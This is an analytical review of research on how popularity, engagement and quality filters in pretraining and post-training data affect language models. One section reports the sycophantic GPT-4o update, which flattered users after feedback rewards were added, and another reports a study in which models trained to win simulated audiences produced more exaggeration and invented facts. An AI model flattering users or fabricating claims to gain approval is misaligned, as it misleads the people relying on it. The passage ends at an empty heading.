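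They mainly used two other measures of centrality. Betweenness is the fraction of shortest routes between other sites that pass through a given site. In the six-site web above, every route to the publisher passes through the newspaper, so the newspaper has a high score. Katz centrality counts every route that leads to a site but gives longer ones less weight. On the real web, Facebook, Google and YouTube have the highest betweenness, and the sites with the lowest include those of a dance-film production company and a personal creative writing blog.

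| Training data | Average score on 23 tests |
|---|---|
| Uniform random sample | 39.8% |
| Highest PageRank (approximated) | 39.6% |
| Most central, by betweenness | 39.4% |
| Least central, by betweenness | 40.0% |
| Most central, by Katz | 39.2% |
| Least central, by Katz | 40.5% |
| Half most central and half least central, by betweenness | 41.4% |
| Highest DCLM classifier scores | 42.3% |
| Half-and-half mixture, with centrality and classifier scores combined | 43.8% |

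Central sites alone did slightly worse than a random sample on every measure, and obscure sites did slightly better. An equal mixture of the two beat both. But the quality classifier alone scored 42.3%, 0.9 points above the mixture, so centrality appears to add 1.5 points to reach the headline 43.8%.

There is fairly good evidence that training on obscure sites helps with factual knowledge. Under both measures, models trained on them scored more than a point higher on the knowledge tests than models trained on the random sample. On questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, models trained on central sites got 10.1% and 12.0% right, compared with 14.5% and 16.5% for obscure sites and 15.3% for the random sample.

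The evidence that central sites are better for reasoning is much weaker. The summary table in Badoni and colleagues gives the random sample an average of 19.0% on four reasoning tests, but the individual scores listed (15.8, 42.3, 17.1 and 3.1) average 19.6%. With the corrected figure, central sites gained 0.3 points over the random sample on one measure and 0.8 on the other, while obscure sites gained 0.2 and 0.6. One of the four tests appears to have only 32 questions, so one right answer would move the average by 0.8 points.

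The mixture's gain may also be overstated, because it was the best of six mixtures and the researchers picked it using the same tests that produced its score. More than half of the gain came from three of the 23 tests. Still, five of the six mixtures beat the random sample, which would be unlikely if mixing did nothing. With a smaller model of 412 million parameters, the same equal mixture scored 31.5%, a point below the random sample, and the best mixture gained only 0.1 points. Badoni and colleagues suggest that larger models benefit more from the variety, which is possible, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

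Combining centrality with the classifier gave steadier results at the larger size, where all 18 combinations beat the classifier alone by between 0.5 and 1.5 points. The reason is unclear. Before multiplying or dividing the two scores, the published method replaces each one with e raised to the power of the score minus the highest score. Facebook has the highest betweenness, 0.198, and most sites are below 0.00001, so Facebook gets a 1 and nearly every other site gets almost exactly 0.82. If the researchers applied the formula as written, the classifier's quality score almost entirely determined the ranking, except for a handful of giant hubs.

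## What does a model learn from posts that got the most engagement?

In a 2025 experiment, training on short, very popular posts from Twitter/X made language models worse at reasoning and at using long texts. Training on random posts from the same site caused much of the same decline, so popularity explains only part of the decline. Reactions can also enter training later, when developers use them to score a model's answers. This scoring appears to have rewarded flattery and, in simulations, false claims.

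### Sorting posts by reactions

An engagement signal measures popularity by the reactions a platform records from its users, such as likes, reposts and upvotes. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested what such a signal selects by splitting a collection of public posts in two ways.

The first split used length and engagement. "Junk" posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes combined, while control posts had more than 100 tokens and at most 500 such reactions. For the second split, GPT-4o-mini labelled posts by content as high quality or as junk, which included conspiracy theories, clickbait, spam and boasts about holidays. Its labels matched those of three human annotators 76% of the time, on a sample where guessing would match about half the time.

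Popularity had almost no correlation with either length or GPT-4o-mini's labels, so the two splits picked out different posts.

The control posts in the first split weren't necessarily good writing. Only 1.3% of the collected posts had more than 100 tokens. A post of 280 characters, Twitter's usual limit, holds about 60 or 70 tokens of ordinary English, so many of the longer ones were probably full of links, tags or numbers. About 21% of the control posts were near-copies of other control posts, compared with 6% of the junk posts.

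Some of the published details are inconsistent. According to the paper, the posts date from 2010, when the limit was 140 characters, and 2.84% of the million posts got more than 500 reactions. That makes 28,400 popular posts, which at under 30 tokens each are too few to fill the 1.22 million tokens of junk. The team probably used a newer and larger collection than the paper describes.

### What happened to the models

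The researchers took four finished models, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and three of Alibaba's Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion, and continued pretraining them on the posts. Each corpus had 1.22 million tokens, about a five-millionth of the Olmo 3 mixture, and each model went through it three times. They then tuned every model on 5,000 instructions with answers so that it would still respond to requests.

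The table shows Llama's scores out of 100. The science questions come from school tests, and the long-text tests require the model to find information scattered through about 4,000 tokens. For the risk score, GPT-4o rated the model's responses to harmful requests.

| Continued training on | Science questions, step by step | Long texts | Risk (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
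| Ordinary web pages, from C4 | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Long posts with at most 500 reactions | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| Short posts with over 500 reactions | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |
| Posts labelled high quality | 76.6 | 93.8 | 83.8 |
| Posts labelled junk | 67.7 | 86.2 | 84.4 |

The short, popular posts did the most harm on all three measures, but random posts caused about half as much loss on science questions and three-quarters as much on long texts. The main comparison, between short popular posts and long unpopular ones, therefore overstates what a developer would gain by removing popular posts from an ordinary sample of Twitter/X.

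The risk scores are the weakest evidence, because every kind of further training raised them, including training on web pages. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) describes the same effect after tuning on maths problems, sentiment labels and code. Xing and colleagues also give the control group's risk score as 77.6 in the main text and 68.0 in the appendix, and don't explain the difference. The gap between junk and control is 11 points with the first figure and 21 with the second.

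The team also mixed junk and control posts. As the share of junk rose from 0% to 20%, 50%, 80% and 100%, the science score fell from 72.1 to 71.2, 69.3, 64.1 and 57.2. Most of the drop came after junk passed half of the corpus. Under the content split, replacing a fifth of the junk with high-quality posts eliminated the drop on science questions. A model trained on a corpus in which viral posts are a small minority would probably decline much less than these models did.

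Llama was also the most sensitive of the four models. On the step-by-step science questions, it scored 15 points lower after training on junk posts than after training on control posts. The two larger Qwen models scored four or five points lower, and the smallest Qwen model scored about seven points lower.

The personality results depend even more on Llama. The researchers gave each model a multiple-choice personality questionnaire, and Llama's psychopathy score rose from 2.2 to 75.7 after the short, popular posts and to 39.7 after the control posts. The two larger Qwen models scored about 1 and 2 after the short, popular posts. Those posts were angrier and more negative than the control posts and used "I" more often, so Llama may have learned their tone.

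### Popularity without shortness

To separate the effects of length and popularity, Xing and colleagues reran the Llama experiment with one factor at a time. They compared short posts with long ones, regardless of popularity, and compared posts that had more than 500 reactions with posts that had none, regardless of length.

| Posts compared | Science questions | Long texts | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
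| Short against long | −10 | −16.9 | +28.6 |
| Popular against ignored | −16.6 | −13.7 | +6.4 |
| Short and popular against long and less popular | −17.6 | −19.5 | +11.2 |

Popularity mattered more than shortness for reasoning, but less for long texts and safety. The two effects overlap, since their combined loss is far smaller than the sum of their separate losses. Random posts also gave results between those of popular and ignored posts, as expected. On science questions, Llama scored 70.7 after training on ignored posts, 66.8 after random ones and 54.1 after popular ones. This is fairly good evidence that a post's reaction count carries information that its length doesn't.

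It isn't clear what that information is. A post may collect reactions because its author is famous, as the researchers point out, or because it is funny or makes people angry. They compared the language of the posts only for the combined split, so either factor in that split could explain the differences in anger and negativity.

Llama got 402 of 1,172 science questions wrong after training on short posts, and 501 wrong after training on short, popular posts. GPT-4o-mini sorted these wrong answers by type. Based on the published percentages, the model trained on popular posts gave about 375 wrong answers with no reasoning, compared with about 120 for the other model, but made fewer errors of all other types, about 125 compared with 280. Training on popular posts seems to have taught the model to answer without reasoning.

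When the researchers asked the models for only the answer, with no steps, the gap between the junk and control models shrank from 15 points to 5. A large part of the loss therefore looks like a change in how the model answers, along with a smaller loss of knowledge or skill.

### Trying to undo the damage

Asking the damaged Llama to criticise and revise its own answers made it less accurate. Criticism from GPT-4o-mini worked much better, and after six rounds the damaged Llama skipped its reasoning about as rarely as the original did. But a stronger model's comments also supply some of the reasoning, so this doesn't show that Llama's own ability to reason was intact.

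Further training only partly reversed the decline. Xing and colleagues tried instruction tuning on up to 50,000 examples, with 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, and separately tried more training on control posts. Instruction tuning worked better, but the best results were still below the original model's by 17.3 points on science questions, 9 on long texts and 17.4 on safety.

The researchers conclude that the damage is deeply internalised, but their tests of these remedies don't establish that. The first table shows that the control posts also lower an undamaged model's scores, and the instruction examples may do the same. On the harder science questions, answered without step-by-step reasoning, the paper gives the original Llama a score of 53.2 in one place and 47.5 in another, where it had apparently been through the same tuning as the other models. Neither remedy uses data like the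 varied, trillion-token mixture from which the model learned its abilities.

Making the training steps a tenth as large also shrank the gap on long texts from 19 points to 4. With the smaller steps, Llama scored 87.6 after training on junk posts and 91.9 after training on control posts.

### Why likes and karma select different text

The results suggest filtering out short posts with many reactions, although Xing and colleagues call only for careful curation and don't propose a cut-off. Such a filter would be the reverse of the WebText rule, which kept pages linked from Reddit posts with at least 3 karma.

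The two rules can both be right because they select different things. OpenAI used Reddit votes on links to choose which linked pages to collect, and these were often full news articles. Likes on Twitter/X select the posts themselves, and a post of under 30 tokens has little room for an explanation. When people vote on explanations, as on the Reddit forum that supplied examples for the DCLM classifier, the top-voted texts can be useful.

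The thresholds also have different effects. A minimum of 3 karma mostly removes links that nobody noticed, while a minimum of 500 reactions keeps only the top 3% of posts, where an author's following and the site's promotion probably matter more. The alternatives to the selected text differ too, since OpenAI was trying to avoid a web crawl full of unintelligible text, whereas Xing and colleagues compared posts with other posts.

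Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on another platform, or independently on Twitter/X. The researchers who ran it expect that Reddit, with its topic communities and longer discussions, might give different results. The most useful missing test would compare widely liked long articles with ignored ones, because nearly all the posts in the popularity-only comparison were short.

### When reactions score the model's own answers

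After pretraining, developers refine a model through post-training. This includes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, one or more reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. User reactions can supply one of those signals.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this went wrong in an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged their anger or impulsive plans. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

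Among other changes, the update added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made the sycophancy worse because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

Giving user feedback more weight can make a flattering answer outscore an honest one. Suppose the honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback, and the flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.58. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.65. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI did not publish its weights.

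OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users before release, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it based on the users' response. The user test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it had the same weakness as the new reward. Recommender systems have the same problem when developers test them on clicks that an earlier recommender helped to produce.

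This is OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake, and it includes no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and says each change may have contributed. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

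### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, isolated the effect of audience approval more cleanly, though with simulated people. Two open 8-billion-parameter models, one Qwen and one Llama, wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members with different biographies, who chose between two versions of each message. El and Zou then trained the models on the versions most of the audience preferred. In a second method, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

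Qwen's social media posts improved the most under the second method, winning 57.5% of contests against the untrained model. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, flagged disinformation in 4.8% of the posts, up from 1.7%, even though the instructions had told the models to stay truthful. One post raised a bombing's death toll from the reported "at least 78" to 80.

Llama's posts also won more often, but its disinformation rate fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Some of the other increases are tiny in absolute terms. Misleading claims in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 40%, which is about four more pitches in 1,024. Two of the abstract's three headline comparisons also combine figures from different runs. For example, the abstract pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation.

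El and Zou repeated the study with an audience defined by demographic traits such as age and income instead of biographies. Misleading sales claims and populist rhetoric rose again, by 18% and 19% on average, but election disinformation didn't change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The evidence that training models to win approval makes them worse is therefore reasonably good for exaggeration and populism, but mixed for outright falsehood.

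Real people preferred the product descriptions Llama wrote after training to its earlier ones in 520 of 925 comparisons, close to what the simulation predicted. But the models never learned from real people's choices, and the simulated audience judged only the messages. An invented detail, such as "silicone material" in a pitch for a smartwatch case whose description never mentions silicone, could therefore win votes without penalty. El and Zou suggest that real users might punish fabrications because they can check them. Flattery is harder to check, and ChatGPT's thumbs ratings came from real users.

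## Does filtering for quality cost variety, and when does that matter?

Strict quality filters can narrow the range of text in a corpus, and the loss matters most when a model trains on the remaining text many times. In small experiments, models with enough parameters and training predicted new text better when trained on raw web pages than on any filtered version of them. The researchers estimate that repeating this result with a whole web archive would take about 2,000 times the computation of today's largest training runs, so for now filtering usually helps. None of the experiments counted popular and unpopular sources, so they are only indirect evidence about popularity bias.

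### Better text or more of it

A developer with a pool of P tokens can keep a fraction k of them and train a model on T tokens in total. The number of times the model goes through the kept text is then:

passes = T / (k × P)

As long as the number of passes stays below 1, the model never sees anything twice, so a stricter filter adds no repetition. But halving k doubles the number of passes, and at some point the model would learn more from a mediocre page it has never seen than from a good page it has seen ten times.

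Strict filters already bring the largest models near that point. DCLM-Baseline, the corpus the DCLM classifier was built to produce, has about 3.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb calls for about 20 training tokens per parameter, so a model with a trillion parameters would go through it more than five times. Earlier research found that repeating text helps less after about four passes.

Developers also repeat some sources more than others. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on its Wikipedia text 3.4 times but on its Common Crawl text less than once, which gave extra weight to a very well-known source.

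In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) compared better text with more text by training small models for 1.6 billion tokens each. Training once on 1.6 billion tokens of raw web text worked better than training 32 times on 50 million tokens of filtered text from DCLM-Baseline. When both kinds of text were repeated equally often, the filtered text worked better. The filter therefore improved the text, but not by enough to make up for discarding about 97% of it. The researchers expect a moderate filter to beat both raw and strictly filtered text, though they tested only mixtures of the two.

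Repetition does more harm to mixture-of-experts models, a design many recent large models use, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. Ordinary models, which use every parameter on every token, showed little harm from about eight passes over the same text, while mixture-of-experts models began to show harm at four. The mixture-of-experts models beat ordinary models on fresh text but fell behind them at 32 passes. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, reduced the damage, but no method worked as well as fresh text. If this holds at larger scales, strict filtering is a worse tradeoff for the models that developers now favour. However, the filter comparison covered only models that use 80 million parameters at a time.

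### Training on the raw web

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested whether a developer with enough computation should filter at all. The title refers to an essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that simple methods that use more computation eventually beat methods built on human judgement.

They drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl text and made five filtered versions of it. The last column of the table shows how many times a model would go through each version in a training run of 10 billion tokens.

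| Filter | Share kept | Tokens left | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 670 million | 15 |
| At least two common English words, such as "the" or "with" | 50.4% | 338 million | 30 |
| No excessive repetition | 45.3% | 304 million | 33 |
| English only | 28.2% | 189 million | 53 |
| All of these and similar rules (RefinedWeb) | 13% | 87 million | 115 |
| RefinedWeb rules, removal of duplicates and the DCLM classifier | 2.1% | 14 million | 711 |

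The researchers trained models with 15 million or more parameters on each version, for many different lengths of time. They measured each model's loss in predicting new text, averaged over FineWeb-Edu, the English part of C4, and a set of texts written by a language model.

For the 15-million-parameter model, training on the raw sample gave a higher loss than training on data from any of the four looser filters, even after 100 billion tokens. For models of 330 million parameters or more, the raw sample eventually gave a lower loss than all five filters, and it did so sooner in larger models. The lowest loss overall came from a one-billion-parameter model trained on the raw sample. Some of the test text had itself passed a quality filter, which makes the raw sample's advantage in larger models more striking.

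Three of the five filters only look for English text, common words or repetition, which have little to do with popularity. The DCLM version is the relevant one, but its comparison was the least fair, since a model with hundreds of millions of parameters can easily memorise 14 million tokens. The researchers therefore repeated the test with 100 million DCLM tokens. Training on the raw sample still gave better results once the models were large enough and had trained for long enough.

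### Why large models tolerate junk

Mohri and colleagues also added two kinds of junk text to the raw sample. The first, random strings of letters, raised the loss for a small model, but the gap closed as models grew. The second was extra web pages with their words in random order. Nearly every amount of this shuffled text eventually lowered the loss for a 330-million-parameter model. When "The capital of France is Paris" is shuffled, "France" and "Paris" still appear together, so the model can learn that they are connected.

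A likely explanation is that a large model has enough capacity to handle bad text separately from good text, while in a small model the two compete for the same parameters. Mohri and colleagues proved that a very simple kind of network behaves this way, which makes the explanation plausible but doesn't show that language models do the same.

Size doesn't help when text is wrong but looks just like good text. The researchers analysed such cases using a simplified model whose confidence in an answer is the share of similar training passages that give that answer. In this model, filtering helps if it keeps a larger fraction of the correct passages than of the wrong ones.

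Suppose ten pages give the year a village bridge opened, and eight are correct. If a filter keeps all eight correct pages and one wrong one, the model's confidence in the correct year rises from 80% to 89%. If the filter rejects four correct pages because villagers wrote them in a chatty style, and keeps both wrong ones, confidence falls to 67%. If it rejects all ten, the model learns nothing about the bridge.

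For well-covered subjects, the raw web seems accurate enough. The researchers searched it for pages related to exam questions on subjects such as astronomy and genetics, and had GPT-5 mini judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. Supporting pages outnumbered contradicting ones by more than ten to one. This may not hold for obscure subjects such as village bridges, which are much less documented.

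### How much computation would it take?

Raw text needs more passes to overtake the RefinedWeb version when the pool is larger. For the one-billion-parameter model, this took about one pass through a pool of 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion, and ten through 10 billion. For an 80-million-parameter model, raw text never overtook the RefinedWeb version with the largest pool.

Mohri and colleagues extended these trends to a pool of 240 trillion tokens, all of Common Crawl up to 2023. They estimated a training run's computation as 6 × parameters × tokens. One projection assumed 600 training tokens per parameter and the other four passes through the pool, and both gave roughly 10³⁰ operations. They estimate that today's largest runs use about 5 × 10²⁶ operations and cite a forecast of 10²⁹ for 2030.

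The agreement between the projections is weaker support than it appears, because they describe very different models. By the same formula, 10³⁰ operations would train a model of about 17 trillion parameters for 42 passes over the data, or one of about 170 trillion parameters for four. The target pool is also 24,000 times as large as the largest one tested, so the direction of the trend is better supported than the projected number.

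### When loss and test scores disagree

A filter can raise a model's test scores while making it worse at predicting text. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* trained 350-million-parameter models on smaller and smaller top-scoring fractions of a web corpus, always keeping enough text to avoid repetition. As the filter became stricter, scores on school science questions generally rose, while loss on the filter's own reference corpus usually fell at first and then rose. For two of the reference corpora, models trained with the strictest filters predicted the reference text worse than models trained on unfiltered data.

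An ideal classifier gives a page a score of r / (1 + r), where r is how common that kind of page is in the reference corpus divided by how common it is on the ordinary web. Suppose one kind of page makes up 1% of the reference corpus and 0.5% of the web, so its r is 2 and its score is 0.67. Another kind makes up 0.2% of the reference corpus and 0.02% of the web, so its r is 10 and its score is 0.91. The second kind scores higher, although it is only a fifth as common in the reference corpus.

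A strict filter therefore favours the part of the reference corpus least like the ordinary web. When the researchers split one reference corpus into ten groups by score, stricter filtering made models steadily better at predicting the top group and much worse at predicting the bottom one. The top group was also the most similar to the science test, so test scores improved even though the models predicted a narrower range of text well.

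In another comparison, the researchers grouped web pages by score and trained a model on each group. Models trained on average-scoring pages predicted the top 5% of pages better than a model trained on that top 5%. The researchers suggest that the average pages may be more varied.

On these results, the case against filtering is stronger for predicting text than for answering questions. Mohri and colleagues found roughly the same trends on three question-answering tests, but the scores were noisy. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* found no clear link between computation and the best filter threshold. This doesn't contradict Mohri and colleagues, who saw their effect in models that read small samples repeatedly.

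### What is dimensional collapse?

Researchers usually measure a corpus's variety by using a separate model to turn each document into a list of numbers called an embedding. Documents with similar meanings get similar embeddings. Dimensional collapse means that the embeddings of the selected documents vary along only a few directions.

Suppose an embedding has two numbers, one for how technical a page is and one for how formal it is, scaled to have equal variance. If the two are uncorrelated, the pages vary equally in two directions. If a filter selects pages so that the two numbers have a correlation of 0.9, then 95% of the variation lies along a single direction, from casual and simple to formal and technical. The filter has removed most of the formal pages on simple subjects and most of the casual pages on technical ones.

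The Vendi score expresses this as an effective number of directions. With s₁, s₂ and so on as the share of variation in each direction, it is:

Vendi score = e^−(s₁ ln s₁ + s₂ ln s₂ + …)

Two equal shares give a score of 2, and shares of 95% and 5% give about 1.2.

Fan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Combatting Dimensional Collapse in LLM Pre-Training Data via Diversified File Selection*, found dimensional collapse, a loss of variety, in the files that scored highest for similarity to Wikipedia and books and in those that scored highest for writing style. A model trained on the files similar to Wikipedia and books did better on reading and school science but worse on everyday and physical common sense.

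*Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes quality filtering as a cause of collapse. Its evidence comes partly from the 500 highest-scoring files in a corpus of 590 million, which is far stricter than any filter that developers use. The paper also tested a more ordinary cut-off, keeping 40% of a set of web pages. There, the DCLM classifier's selection was slightly more varied than a random one, with a score of 179 compared with 168 on the paper's measure of variety, the Vendi score.

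### Selecting pages for what is missing

Ma and colleagues' method chooses pages that differ from the ones it has already chosen. It works as follows:

1. An embedding model reads the first 512 tokens of each page, and the program scales the resulting list of numbers to length 1.
2. The program divides the corpus into batches of 1,024 pages and picks a few pages at random to start each batch.
3. It calculates the main directions in which the chosen pages' embeddings lie, and what share of the total lies along each one.
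4. It gives every remaining page in the batch a leverage score, which is high if the page lies along directions that the chosen pages barely cover.
5. It adds the highest-scoring pages to the selection, updates the shares and scores the rest again, until it has kept 40% of the batch.

The leverage score is:

score = z₁² / (s₁ + λ) + z₂² / (s₂ + λ) + …

z₁² is the share of the page along the first direction, s₁ is the share of the chosen pages along that direction, and λ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

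Ma and colleagues give an example with three directions, which we can call news, science and rabbits, although real directions rarely match topics so neatly. The pages chosen so far are 75% news, 24% science and 1% rabbits. Page A is half science and half rabbits, and page B is one-sixth news and five-sixths rabbits. If we ignore λ, page A scores 0.5/0.24 + 0.5/0.01, or about 52, and page B scores 0.167/0.75 + 0.833/0.01, or about 84. The program therefore takes page B, which has more about rabbits.

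Fan and colleagues' earlier method would choose page A. It is designed to even out the variation across directions, but its penalty for covering common subjects is larger than its reward for covering rare ones. It also took 217 hours to process a web crawl that the leverage method processed in three.

Neither method measures quality. A page of gibberish could lie along a rare direction as easily as a page about rabbits, so Ma and colleagues first used ordinary rules to remove spam and duplicates.

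### Does variety make better models?

Choosing for variety alone gives small gains, often smaller than those from choosing for quality alone. Ma and colleagues trained models of 1.1 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens of the selected web pages. The table shows the models' average accuracy on seven common-sense and science tests and their loss on computer code.

| How the method chose 40% of the pages | Vendi score | Test average | Loss on code (lower is better) |
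|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 168 | 47.7% | 2.73 |
| Similar to Wikipedia and books | 168 | 44.8% | Not given |
| Variety, Fan and colleagues' method | 187 | 48.4% | Not given |
| Variety, leverage scores | 204 | 48.9% | 2.56 |
| DCLM classifier | 179 | 50.2% | 2.67 |

The method that imitated well-known sources did worst on the tests, below even random selection. The two selections were about equally varied by the Vendi score, so a loss of variety, as that score measures it, can't explain the result.

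A much larger comparison also found that imitating such sources did badly. In *How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs*, Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues (2026) tested 22 ways of choosing text from C4. They trained each 800-million-parameter model on 524 billion tokens, regardless of how much text was selected. They calculated how large an ordinarily trained model would need to be to match each model's results.

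| How the method chose 10% of the text | Equivalent model size |
|---|---|
| No selection (all of C4) | 800 million |
| At random | 713 million |
| Even coverage of all kinds of text | 802 million |
| A trained quality classifier | 797 million |
| Similar to a trusted reference, typically Wikipedia and books | 476 million |
| Most predictable text | 301 million |
| A language model's judgement of each document | 1.5 billion |

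Training on a tenth of the C4 corpus worked as well as training on all of it when the text was selected for even coverage, and clearly better when a language model judged which text to keep, despite about 28 passes through the selection. This seems to contradict the finding that raw text gives better results in the end. Scale probably explains the difference. Even the 10% selection held about 23 tokens for each of the model's parameters, whereas the one-billion-parameter model that did best on raw text had a pool of less than one token per parameter. An earlier round of cleaning had also removed the weakest text from C4.

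Quality and variety can work together. In *Spokes* (2026), Lee, Choi and colleagues compare documents by their effect on training. Two documents count as similar if learning from them would change a small model's parameters in the same direction. The method gives every document a weight, then adjusts all the weights together to maximise this quantity:

α × ln(average quality) + (1 − α) × ln(Vendi score)

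Quality here is the FineWeb-Edu classifier's score, and α sets the balance between quality and variety. The researchers kept half of each corpus and trained one-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. The figures are average scores on ten tests.

| What the method selected for | DCLM corpus | FineWeb corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random) | 52.5 | 45.1 |
| Removing pages with similar meanings | 52.5 | 44.0 |
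| Variety | 52.9 | 45.6 |
| Quality | 53.0 | 44.6 |
| Both | 54.0 | 46.5 |

Selecting for both quality and variety gave the best result on each corpus. The gains from selecting for variety alone, 0.4 and 0.5 points, are small enough to be due to chance. Selecting for quality alone did poorly on FineWeb because of a single test of yes-or-no questions, on which the model scored 49.5 against 64.1 for random selection. Without that test, selecting for quality beats random selection by about a point, and selecting for both beats quality alone by about half a point.

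### Which subjects lose out?

A general quality filter can keep too little material on one subject, such as computer code. The DCLM classifier kept 18% fewer code-related pages than the leverage method. With web pages as the only training data, the model trained on the classifier's selection had a 4% higher loss on code than the one trained on the leverage selection.

But the classifier also kept about 50% more code pages than random selection, so Ma and colleagues go too far when they describe the filter as systematically excluding code. That description better fits a classifier from QuRating, which kept 17% fewer code pages than random selection, and one from Dolma 3, which kept 29% fewer.

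When a separate code collection made up 30% of the training text, the difference in loss between the two web selections fell to about 2%. Developers routinely add separate collections of code, mathematics and academic papers, so a web filter that scores these too low does limited harm. They don't do this for subjects such as village history or rabbit breeding, so the filter can do more harm there.

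Classifiers that use the same definition of quality also differ in which subjects they cut back. Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea (2025), in *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*, trained a Romanian classifier on the FineWeb-Edu scale of educational value. Food and dining made up a similar share of the Romanian and English web before filtering, but the Romanian filter increased that share and the English one reduced it. Filtering still improved the model's scores on Romanian tests, so average scores can rise even when a filter favors some subjects over others.

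### Varied text from famous sites

Selecting for more varied text can reduce the variety of sources. A large newspaper publishes pages on chess, gardening and politics, whose embeddings differ widely, while a thousand little-known recipe blogs may publish nearly identical pages. A method that selects for variety could therefore take more from the newspaper and less from the blogs. None of these studies counted the websites behind the selected pages, so it isn't known whether such methods reduce or increase the share of popular sources.

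Badoni and colleagues' mixture of well-linked and obscure sites is still the closest test of source variety, and its benefit was uncertain. The audits of early filters examined whose websites were removed, but didn't include training models on the remaining data.

Perplexity filters, which keep text that a language model can easily predict, provide the clearest evidence of filtering against obscure subjects. Sachdeva and colleagues show examples of informative, well-written pages that such a filter scored poorly, including a detailed account of an art installation in Manchester. Names and word combinations that are rare in a model's training data make a page harder to predict, so the filter penalises pages for being unfamiliar. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often this happens, but perplexity filtering also did worst in the table of ways to choose text from C4.

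The tests would also miss much of the damage. Scores on school science and common sense questions, and average loss on web text, depend mostly on knowledge that appears on many pages, so a filter could remove every page about a village and barely change them.

Training on the raw crawl would remove the filter's preferences but not the crawler's, which favour well-linked websites.

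## Do models repeat the popularity they saw in training?

Language models favour popular choices in several kinds of task. They suggest highly cited papers, write Python when nobody specifies a programming language, and mostly choose a river when asked for a metaphor for time. AI search is a partial exception, because it cites slightly less popular websites than ordinary search does. Most researchers can't examine the training data, which makes it much harder to tell whether models exaggerate the popularity in it or simply repeat it. One group that could examine the data counted names only after filtering, so its results can't show how much the filter contributed to the bias.

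### Counting names in a training corpus

The Allen Institute publishes the whole training corpus of its Olmo 3 models. For *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, researchers at the University of Innsbruck indexed all 7.4 trillion tokens of it. They drew 5,000 random people, and as many places, organisations, works of art and products, from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They measured each entity's exposure by counting how often its name and aliases appeared in the corpus, then kept the 200 least exposed and the 200 most exposed of each type, 2,000 in all.

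The researchers compared exposure with visits to each entity's Wikipedia page from July 2015 to December 2024. They also asked two Olmo models (7 billion and 32 billion parameters) which entity in a pair was more popular, and combined the answers into a ranking. The table shows how closely each measure's ranking matched the ranking by exposure, averaged over the five types.

| Entities | Wikipedia visits | 7B model's judgements | 32B model's judgements |
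|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.755 | 0.737 | 0.795 |
| 200 least exposed of each type | 0.101 | 0.283 | 0.308 |
| 200 most exposed of each type | 0.408 | 0.450 | 0.509 |

The figures in the top row are high partly because the sample leaves out everything between the two extremes. Suppose a measure can tell the famous entities from the obscure ones but ranks them at random inside each group. Its rank correlation over all 400 entities of a type is still 0.75. For any measure that separates the two groups perfectly:

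overall correlation = 0.75 + 0.25 × (average correlation inside the two groups)

So a model could get most of the 0.795 just by distinguishing household names from nearly unknown entities. The rows for the separate groups are more informative. Among the least exposed entities, the 32B model's judgements explain about 10% of the variation in the exposure ranking, which is low but well above the roughly 1% that Wikipedia visits explain.

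The researchers conclude that the models' judgements follow exposure more closely than they follow Wikipedia visits. Their main table can't establish this because it omits the correlation between judgements and visits. If exposure correlates at 0.795 with the judgements and 0.755 with the visits, the correlation between judgements and visits could be anything from about 0.2 to almost 1. The table does support the narrower claim that the 32B model's judgements correlate more strongly with exposure than Wikipedia visits do. For the 7B model, this holds within the two groups but not over the whole sample.

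Some of the agreement may also come from the names themselves. The researchers counted strings of text, and a model can respond to how rare a name in a question is without having learned anything about the entity's fame.

The researchers counted names in a corpus that the Olmo team had already filtered and mixed. Counting the same 2,000 names in the unfiltered crawl would show which ones the filter made more or less common. Without that comparison, the study is evidence that exposure shapes what a model treats as popular, but not that filtering made the model's view of popularity more skewed than the web's.

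A model can also judge popularity accurately without favouring popular things. A model that ranks Paris as more popular than a village is correct. It would show popularity bias if it recommended Paris when the village was the better answer.

### Which papers do models cite?

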